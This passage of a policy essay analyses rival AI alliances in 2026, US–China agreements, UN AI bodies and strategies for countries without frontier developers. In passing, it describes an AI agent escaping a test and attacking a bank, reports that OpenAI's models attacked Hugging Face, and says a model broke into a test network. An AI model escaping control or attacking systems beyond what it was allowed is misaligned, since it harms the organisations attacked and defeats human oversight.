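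By October the department had told the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence". Super intelligence is the administration's name for AI of every kind, so the statement applies to a programme for training civil servants as much as to frontier research. But it is softer than the draft, which objected to membership rather than substantive engagement. Kazakhstan might satisfy Washington by staying in WAICO and doing very little there, though the department might decide only afterwards what counted as substantive.

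Kazakhstan had not been expelled by the autumn. RUSI still described it as a member of both groups on 22 October, and *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still discussed both partnerships in November. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did most other Pax Silica members, so little can be inferred from its absence. The delay over its first supercomputer suggests how Washington could apply pressure without expelling anyone. A slow licence for Ekibastuz would hurt Kazakhstan more than losing its place in a non-binding declaration.

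### Indonesia and Singapore

Indonesia joined WAICO as a founding member and has not joined Pax Silica. It has nickel and copper, which the AI supply chain needs. Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council, said the country should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system". *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (Indra and Tasyarani, 2026) reports that the government insists it will keep working with both China and the United States.

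*Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) quotes analysts who warn that membership in WAICO could limit Indonesia's access to American models and proprietary technology. No such restriction has been reported, and the 18-day ban in June was no harsher on Indonesia than on Japan. An Indonesian official could reasonably conclude that staying out of WAICO would not have made that access much more secure.

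Singapore would be a harder case for the State Department. It was one of the first seven Pax Silica signatories, signed again in San Francisco, and says it is considering joining WAICO. American AI firms are investing there, and Anthropic is opening an office. If Singapore joins WAICO, Washington will have to either lose a close partner or make an exception to its rule, which Kazakhstan would quickly point out.

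### Rules made without other countries

The commitments most likely to affect the leading models came from talks that included no third country. On 29 September 2026, American AI companies and President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

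People abroad may benefit from this. If an auditor finds that a company protects its weights badly and the company fixes the problem, a power company in Kenya is safer too. But the Kenyan government has no part in choosing the auditors or writing the standards, and it will see the auditors' findings only if somebody publishes them. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment rather than a fine. On paper, that makes them weaker than the EU's rules, but companies that need chip licences, government contracts and goodwill in Washington have good reasons to comply.

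Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit on 24 September. The Swedish essay *Har Sverige någon chans att hänga med i AI-utvecklingen?* (Vagerstam, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents that affect national security, such as AI-driven cyberattacks. They also agreed to start work on a way for their militaries to communicate in a crisis, and planned to meet again in November. Otherwise the main result was a two-month extension of their trade truce, to 10 January 2027.

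A hotline could prevent a serious misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and attacked a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, American officials could call Beijing and explain before anyone retaliated. The hotline wouldn't prevent the escape, because it does not limit what either country's developers may train or release. And because it connects only Washington and Beijing, Indonesia would have to rely on ordinary diplomacy or a statement from the company if the same agent attacked a bank in Jakarta.

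The two governments had reached one earlier agreement on AI, in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements place no burden on either country's AI industry and cover dangers that frighten the two governments about equally.

### The United Nations, Delhi and the Council of Europe

Every country has a vote in the United Nations General Assembly, which created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others. The Assembly scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

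No more than two panel members may have the same nationality, so Americans and Chinese can hold at most four of the 40 seats. The Assembly confirmed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. China and many American allies voted in favour. The vote was a rare case of other countries overruling Washington on AI, but they had little power to give the panel. Its reports must be "non-prescriptive", which means they can describe a risk but not recommend a response. The panel also has no right to inspect models, so it depends on what developers and testing bodies such as Britain's AISI disclose about closed ones.

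The AI summits have grown since Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories. The Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the Global South. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. Support was probably broad partly because the declaration is voluntary and India had shifted the agenda towards access, skills and economic development. Several leading developers also promised to publish aggregate data about how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Those promises address a real gap, but nobody can penalise a developer that breaks them. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI altogether.

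The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, has produced the main binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on AI requires governments to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, five of them Latin American and none African. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, exempts national security and lets each government decide how to apply its principles to private companies. A country could therefore ratify it without giving frontier developers any new duty to test their models.

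| Arrangement | Who took part | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 countries by August 2026 | Yes | No | Non-binding |
| WAICO | 29 founding countries | No | Yes | Treaty, with few known duties |
| White House accord | American firms and the US government | Yes | No | Voluntary |
| Trump–Xi hotline | Two governments | Yes | Yes | Political agreement |
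| Delhi declaration | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
| UN panel | Open to experts from all 193 members | Voted against its membership | Voted for | Advice only |
| Council of Europe convention | 57 countries and the EU in the negotiations | Signed in 2024 | No | Binding after ratification |

### How much influence the Global South has

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, counts the countries that took part in seven international AI initiatives outside the United Nations, including the Bletchley declaration and the Council of Europe negotiations. Seven rich countries took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

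The new groups have changed which countries take part more than how many do. Pax Silica and WAICO together have 53 members (25 + 29 − 1, since only Kazakhstan is in both), and about 140 of the UN's 193 members are in neither. But WAICO has ten African founders, compared with three African signatories to the Bletchley Declaration. Canada, which took part in all seven of the earlier initiatives, belongs to neither new group.

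Attendance is also a poor measure of influence. Okolo and Raji argue that Western governments and companies dominate AI rulemaking and push other countries' priorities aside. They link this to shortages of money, infrastructure and trained people. A foreign ministry with one official for all digital policy cannot follow the UN Dialogue, WAICO, the summits and a dozen standards committees at once, so it may sign a declaration without having influenced the text.

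Others think this picture underestimates these countries' influence. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls them "swing countries" and argues that Beijing has to court them to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a network of allies. Beijing's need for partners gives them bargaining power, and Kazakhstan is the best evidence of it. Within a few weeks, the country signed agreements with American partners on a very large data-centre project, and its president got a place of honour in Shanghai. India used its turn as host to put languages and access on the agenda of a summit series that had begun with a focus on catastrophic risk. A large majority approved the UN panel's members despite American objections. Some governments, including Kenya's and Brazil's, are also trying to write strict laws at home.

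Most of these successes concern investment, agendas and appointments. No country from the Global South has yet clearly got a frontier developer to change a model, delay a release or guarantee access, although the EU has few such cases either. Bargaining power also belongs mainly to countries with minerals, cheap energy or a big market. Kazakhstan and Indonesia have some of these, but Malawi has few and would depend on larger countries to raise its concerns.

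### Whether two parties agree more easily

Concentration might have one advantage for everyone else. If two countries control nearly all frontier AI, an agreement between them could make the whole field safer without waiting for 191 other governments. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups find it easier to provide something that benefits everyone, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and can see who isn't contributing.

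Having fewer parties makes agreement easier only if those few are not much more reluctant than the rest. As an invented example, suppose each government has a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposed rule and decides independently. Two governments would both accept it 81 percent of the time, the ten San Francisco signatories 35 percent of the time and all 29 founders of WAICO only 5 percent. But the two governments that matter here are rivals. If each had only a 20 percent chance of accepting, they would agree 4 percent of the time, slightly less often than the 29 founders would at 90 percent each.

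The partial ban on nuclear testing is an encouraging precedent. Talks among many countries had dragged on for years before American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963 and finished a treaty in about ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and more than 100 countries later signed it. People everywhere were exposed to less fallout, though most of their governments had taken no part in the Moscow talks. But France and China refused to join and kept testing. A training run in a private data centre is also much easier to hide than an atmospheric explosion, which the three governments could detect from far away.

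In practice, AI agreements would also have to bind more than two parties, because each government would have to make its own developers comply. The White House accord relies on voluntary promises even from American firms. And no agreement could recall the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

The main objection is that the United States and China may consider only their own losses. Suppose a safety rule would cost American and Chinese developers $10 billion and prevent expected damage of $4 billion in the United States, $3 billion in China and $15 billion elsewhere. The world would gain $12 billion overall, but the two countries would lose $3 billion, so they would have no selfish reason to adopt the rule. If it instead prevented $12 billion of damage in the two countries, they would adopt it, and everyone else would be protected without having voted on it.

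The missing vote therefore matters more for some dangers than for others. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control would hurt Americans and Chinese along with everybody else, so a deal between Washington and Beijing on such dangers could serve Nigerians quite well. Weak safeguards in Hausa, or fraud aimed at people with poorly protected bank accounts, would harm the two powers much less. Neither government has any reason to raise the sudden loss of access in talks with the other, because each wants to keep the power to cut foreigners off.

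Even a good agreement could leave other countries worse off in some ways. If Trump and Xi agreed that no developer may publish the weights of a model that hacks as well as Mythos 5, attackers everywhere would have fewer tools. But a Kenyan bank could not download such a model to check its own systems, and the hospital in Recife might lose its replacement for an American service. Both might accept that in exchange for guaranteed access to a closed model, but only a government in the talks could ask for that guarantee.

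## Proposed strategies for countries without a frontier developer

Few governments take part in talks between Washington and Beijing, so most need another way to secure access to frontier models, or to manage without it. Researchers proposed several conflicting plans in 2026. Some want countries to build models together, others advise them to buy American ones quickly, and others want them to exploit the parts of the chip supply chain they already control. The researchers disagree partly because they have different expectations about how AI will develop.

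### Four scenarios

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment base their advice on two unknowns: how fast the best models will improve, and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

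In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group develops systems that nobody else can easily copy. The leading laboratories learn to block distillation and keep their methods secret, while export controls preserve the American lead in chips. As the models' hacking and military abilities grow, American security agencies push to limit who may use them. Some allied governments might keep access for their own agencies, but the public would lose access to the most powerful models. Countries would do best to hold something the United States needs, in the chip supply chain or elsewhere, so that the American government hesitates to cut them off.

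Different policies would work best in the other three scenarios. In Tiered Access, the best models are also far ahead, but they improve slowly enough for a government to spend a year negotiating without falling too far behind. Close allies would gain most, and countries with little to offer would get whatever access was left. In Transform or Die, anyone can get a very capable model cheaply, so the countries whose companies and ministries reorganise fastest gain most. A country that depends on call centres could lose its foreign customers within a few years. In Adopt for Advantage, the gentlest scenario, cheap models are nearly as good as the best, late starters have time to catch up, and money spent on training a national frontier model is mostly wasted.

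In September 2026 the premium looked fairly small for general work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a broad index of ability, at 60 percent of the price. It also compared the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete in half of their attempts. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, and open models were about 4.4 months behind. The lag corresponds to a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74, so when the best closed model can complete 12-hour tasks, the best open one can complete tasks of about seven hours.

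The two unknowns are linked, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge. If the length of tasks closed models can complete doubled every two months and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the factor would rise to about 4.6. The open model could then complete tasks of only 2.6 hours, compared with 12 hours for the leader. The world could therefore move from Transform or Die to Chokepoint World even if open developers fell no further behind in months. The premium also varies by task. For example, GPT-6 Astra broke into the Zero Energy test network, but Kimi K3.1 Pro could not.

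*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) instead sorts possible futures by whether models become interchangeable and how much capital a company needs to enter the market. In its "Brent Crude AI" scenario, models are as interchangeable as oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. Carnegie's grid doesn't distinguish this from a market with hundreds of cheap suppliers. The difference would matter to a buyer, because a government can more easily control a handful of producers.

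Nobody knows which scenario will occur, so Winter-Levy and colleagues look for policies that help in most of them. Their main recommendation is leverage over the supply chain, but they also recommend keeping options open and gathering information. They warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s. Both investments succeeded, so they are little evidence of how often investing under such uncertainty works.

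### Adopting foreign models quickly

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, published their paper, *The Race Worth Winning*. They say middle powers do not control how AI is built, but have working economies and bureaucracies that AI can improve, which the least developed countries often lack.

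Adoption might matter more than having the best model. Suppose an ordinary model saves 20 percent of staff time in each tax office department that uses it, and a frontier model saves 25 percent. An office that uses the ordinary model in every department saves 20 percent overall, while one that uses the frontier model in only a fifth of its departments saves 5 percent. The example also weakens part of the case for adoption, because the first office could have used an open-weight model and avoided depending on an American company.

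Leicht nevertheless wants middle powers to import American AI, and in *Import Imperatives* describes this as the counterpart to a report on how Washington could promote such exports to its allies. But successful adoption makes losing access more harmful. A ministry that had rebuilt its work around Fable 5 by June would have suffered far more than one still running a trial.

The economist Cristina Caffarra objects both to Europe's dependence on American models and to what it would concede for access to them. In October Leicht proposed that Europe combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) calls this a recipe for "further capture". A month later, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) also attacked *Europe 2031*, an essay that imagines European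 economic collapse within five years without frontier models. Caffarra argues that once Europeans believe this, they will concede almost anything for access, including energy and permitting incentives for the big American cloud companies.

Buyers negotiate badly when they think a product is indispensable, but whether integrating a foreign model leads to capture by its supplier depends heavily on the contract. A German machine maker that keeps its sensor data and regularly tests a second model on the same work can switch suppliers if prices rise. If the contract lets the American supplier train on the data, the manufacturer could end up paying to create its own competitor.

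### Building together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Paris Peace Forum and the Oxford Martin School, proposes that a group of "AI bridge powers" pool compute, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. According to the Oxford Martin School, members could share the large first stage of training, combine specialised data and pay jointly for experts to label it. They would also pursue research that doesn't depend on matching American scale, and sell to industries that need reliable tools they control.

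The blueprint relies on more than €20 billion worth of European computing sites, including the planned gigafactories. A joint project would have to compete with the sites' other customers for the computing time needed for a long training run.

Anton Leicht has also argued for a joint frontier project. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, Leicht says that countries without their own frontier models will by default get all of the risks and few of the benefits. Leicht estimates that the project would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.6 percent of the combined GDP of the G7 countries other than the United States. The five largest American spenders expect to invest over $700 billion in 2026, an average of $140 billion each. The group could therefore nearly match the average company at 2026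 levels, though the companies would probably be spending more by the time the governments agreed on funding.

A joint model could also recreate the original problem on a smaller scale. If the weights were stored only in France, the French government could cut off Japan during a dispute. To prevent this, each member would need its own copy and enough chips to run it, but every extra copy would make theft more likely.

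Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a more modest plan called "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what needs scale, such as large training runs and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for factories, robots, power grids, railways and hospitals instead of trying to beat American chatbots. American companies are less entrenched in these areas, and a buyer may care more about who controls the system than about its price.

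China is a strong competitor in this field, with 54 percent of the world's new industrial robot installations in 2024 and about 4.5 times as many robots in use as Japan. Brookings therefore limits the plan to customers who might refuse a Chinese controller at any price, such as ports and water companies. This makes the plan more realistic but leaves fewer customers to pay for it.

The governments would enlarge the market by promising to buy. EU public bodies spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. One percent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Most public spending goes on things like roads and medicines, so even 1 percent would be ambitious. But a firm order gives a company revenue to borrow against, and using the product produces operating data to improve it. Japanese companies could bid in European tenders and European companies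 in Japanese ones. Factories could use federated learning to train shared models without sending their raw data anywhere.

Brookings compares two earlier European projects. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery, its own capital and airlines that placed binding orders. Gaia-X, which was meant to give Europe a shared cloud and data infrastructure, had a standards association, little money and no product that any one party was responsible for. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud providers. A middle-power project would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide tens of billions. Joint EU borrowing could fill some of the gap, but every member state must agree to changes to the EU's budget.

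Washington might also retaliate, for instance by attaching conditions to chip licences or using security ties to discourage members. The coalition could stockpile chips and make its software portable between suppliers, but those measures would only delay the effects, because much of its computing would still run on Nvidia hardware.

### Leverage from the supply chain

Countries outside the United States and China control some of the most concentrated steps in chipmaking. Akimitsu finds that these steps are far more concentrated than the use of models, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index.

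| Step | HHI | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography, which prints the circuits | 10,000 | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | 8,100 | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | 4,174 | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |

The packaging figure counts only one company, which has 90 percent of the market (90² = 8,100). For memory, shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would give exactly 4,174. If the two South Korean companies held the 57 and 22 percent shares, grouping companies by country would raise the index to about 6,680. Germany and Japan also matter because they supply optics, materials and other equipment that chip factories need.

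Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends this kind of specialisation because a country that dominates one segment gains influence over the rest. Carnegie considers it valuable in almost every scenario, but Brookings says these positions should not be used to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

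A threat to withhold supplies works only if Washington believes it, and Washington has several reasons to doubt it. One is that a ban on ASML's machines would take effect slowly. ASML sells them to chip factories, many of them in Taiwan and South Korea, which could keep producing with the machines they have. American data centres might not notice a ban for a year or more, while foreigners lost access to Fable within hours. The ban would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea, the two countries the Dutch would most want as partners. A halt in memory shipments would affect American data centres sooner, because every new AI chip needs memory, but Micron could still supply some of it.

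ASML's machines also contain American technology. The company makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and US export rules cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. If the Netherlands stopped delivering the machines, the US could respond by blocking the export of parts to ASML.

Dependence on American military protection is a further constraint. The Netherlands relies on NATO, South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, and Taiwan depends on American weapons and possible American help against a Chinese attack. A government is unlikely to risk that protection for access to a chatbot, though it might accept some friction with the United States over software that defends its power grid.

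The historical record also supports this. *US Economic Statecraft, Asian Economic Diplomacy* (Quah, 2026) describes how Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to align with American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China, so that their companies would not sell China what American companies no longer could. The Dutch position has so far served American policy more than it has constrained it. The June order also covered the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so holding a chokepoint did not spare any of them. The order isn't decisive evidence, because Washington acted in a hurry and none of these countries is known to have bargained for an exemption beforehand.

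Smaller threats are easier to believe. As an invented example, suppose losing frontier models would cost the Dutch economy €5 billion and stopping all of ASML's exports would cost it €20 billion. If the export ban had a 20 percent chance of restoring access, its expected benefit would be only €1 billion. American officials can do the same calculation and would ignore the threat. But if delaying one American order cost €200 million, a 5 percent chance of success would justify it (0.05 × €5 billion = €250 million), provided the United States didn't retaliate.

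An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that middle powers offer the United States a deal rather than threaten it. They would help it stay ahead of China in return for continued access to frontier AI. The essay acknowledges that securing this access is the hard part. Washington has less reason to keep its promise once it has received the help. Delivering the help in instalments would reduce that problem, since middle powers could make each shipment of memory chips or each new data-centre permit conditional on continued access.

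Ordinary lobbying can also work. Quah reports that South Korea objected at several levels when American electric car subsidies in 2022 favoured vehicles assembled in North America. It also sought support from Japan and the EU, and pressed for its cars to qualify through a provision for commercial vehicles. The US Treasury let leased cars qualify that way, without South Korea having to threaten to withhold memory chips.

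### A plan in layers

Woodward and Rogoyski combine several of these ideas, assuming that any one of them may fail. A government would negotiate guarantees of access to the best models, run other models on machines it controls, keep open-weight models as a fallback and pool larger capabilities with its neighbours. It would also train specialists and keep improving basic cybersecurity.

The guarantees are the hardest part to design. Allied customers had no contractual remedy in June because Anthropic could not promise to ignore an export order, so the US government would have to give the guarantee itself. A promise of 90 days' notice would give a hospital time to switch, but Washington is unlikely to wait 90 days if it thinks a model is dangerous. It might more readily agree to exempt named users, such as power companies and cybersecurity agencies, from any general cut-off. This would also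 protect the users that a sudden loss would harm most.

Local hosting and open weights offer protection if the guarantee fails. They also protect customers if a developer goes bankrupt, which an American promise to permit exports would not do. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that frontier laboratories carry unusually heavy debts for their income, and that market forces as well as government orders could make supply unstable.

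To keep the fallback ready, a tax office could run a tenth of its requests through its own open model all year. This would show where the model does worse and keep staff familiar with it. It would also cost money every year for something that may never be needed, so a finance ministry will be tempted to cut it. Carnegie's scenarios give some guidance on how much to spend. The fallback would be almost as good as the original if frontier models have only a small lead, but much worse in Chokepoint World, where the government would need the guarantee.

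### The Netherlands and Kenya

Most of these proposals are for "middle powers", but the term does not always refer to the same countries. Schwab and colleagues note that Leicht uses it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, whereas their own broader definition includes Kenya. Much of the advice suits the Netherlands better than it suits Kenya.

| Proposal | Netherlands | Kenya |
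|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain leverage | Possible through ASML, with serious limits | No comparable position |
| Joint frontier model | Could contribute money, engineers and compute | Could mainly contribute language data |
| Shared public purchasing | Large public buyers inside the EU market | Small orders unless neighbours join |
| Rapid adoption | Useful now, with a tested replacement | Useful where models are cheap and work in local languages |
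| Access guarantee | Could negotiate alone or through the EU | Would need partners or something to trade |
| Local hosting and open weights | Affordable for essential services | Affordable for small models, or by sharing machines |

The Dutch government could reasonably pursue nearly all of these strategies at once. The Netherlands belongs to the EU, has a strong position in lithography and was on the reported list of countries that received Mythos Preview. Its main decision is how to use ASML. Quietly using the company as leverage to ask for exempted users in an access agreement seems more promising than threatening an export ban, and other European countries could support the request. In Chokepoint World, ASML would be the country's most valuable asset. In Adopt for Advantage, it would hardly matter for access, and most of the benefit would come from using cheap models well.

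Kenya cannot follow that plan. Brookings proposes giving members of its coalition access in proportion to what they contribute, which could leave a poorer country with very little. A jointly built model would help Kenya mainly if its owners published the weights. An expensive closed model with a surcharge for Swahili would suit few of the price-conscious African developers Munga describes.

The layered plan can still work for Kenya if it starts with the cheapest layers. Fixing old servers and running a small open model for public services would help in all four scenarios. For larger models, Kenya could share machines with the other seven members of the East African Community. The $1.1 million annual cost of running Kimi K3 would come to about $140,000 per country if split equally. The members would have to agree on whose requests come first, and the country hosting the machines could cut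 off the others.

Kenya has some bargaining power as a customer. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo, argues that the United States has a short and probably shrinking period in which to shape how AI spreads. Washington may therefore offer better terms to a country that could easily choose Qwen. Kenya could ask for lower prices, testing in Swahili and the right to keep its data, and would have more leverage if Uganda and Tanzania asked for the same. But in Chokepoint World, cheap Chinese models would no longer be a close substitute for American ones, and Kenya would lose much of this advantage when it needed it most.

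### What has begun

Of the proposed strategies, adopting foreign models is the furthest along, because companies and governments buy them without waiting for a strategy. Open-weight models are already available as fallbacks, though far fewer organisations have tested one than have downloaded one. National governments are paying for compute and models, but they are doing so separately, while the joint proposals call for countries to pool their capacity.

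Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry. A Japanese government agency selected it, and 44 companies and organisations have invested. It plans to build a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, a general model for text, images and other data around fiscal year 2028, and a model for robots around 2030. Europe and South Korea have not yet made it a joint project with Japan. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would add criteria other than price to public purchases of cloud and AI services. The law had not passed by September, and it falls well short of a binding promise to buy from a coalition.

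Technology agreements between middle powers are increasing rapidly, according to Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures*, which draws on a new database of them. The countries involved include India, France, South Korea, Japan and the Emirates. A count of agreements does not show how much money or computing power changed hands. Tapscott (2026) reports in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* that Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to outline a "Middle Power Charter" at their Montreal summit. Tapscott wants AI governance at the centre of the charter.

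The multinational frontier model is still only a plan with a cost estimate. No government has publicly used lithography, chip packaging or memory as leverage to secure access to a model, and no country is known to have a binding American guarantee against another cut-off. The closest written commitment is Pax Silica's non-binding promise to try to prevent one.
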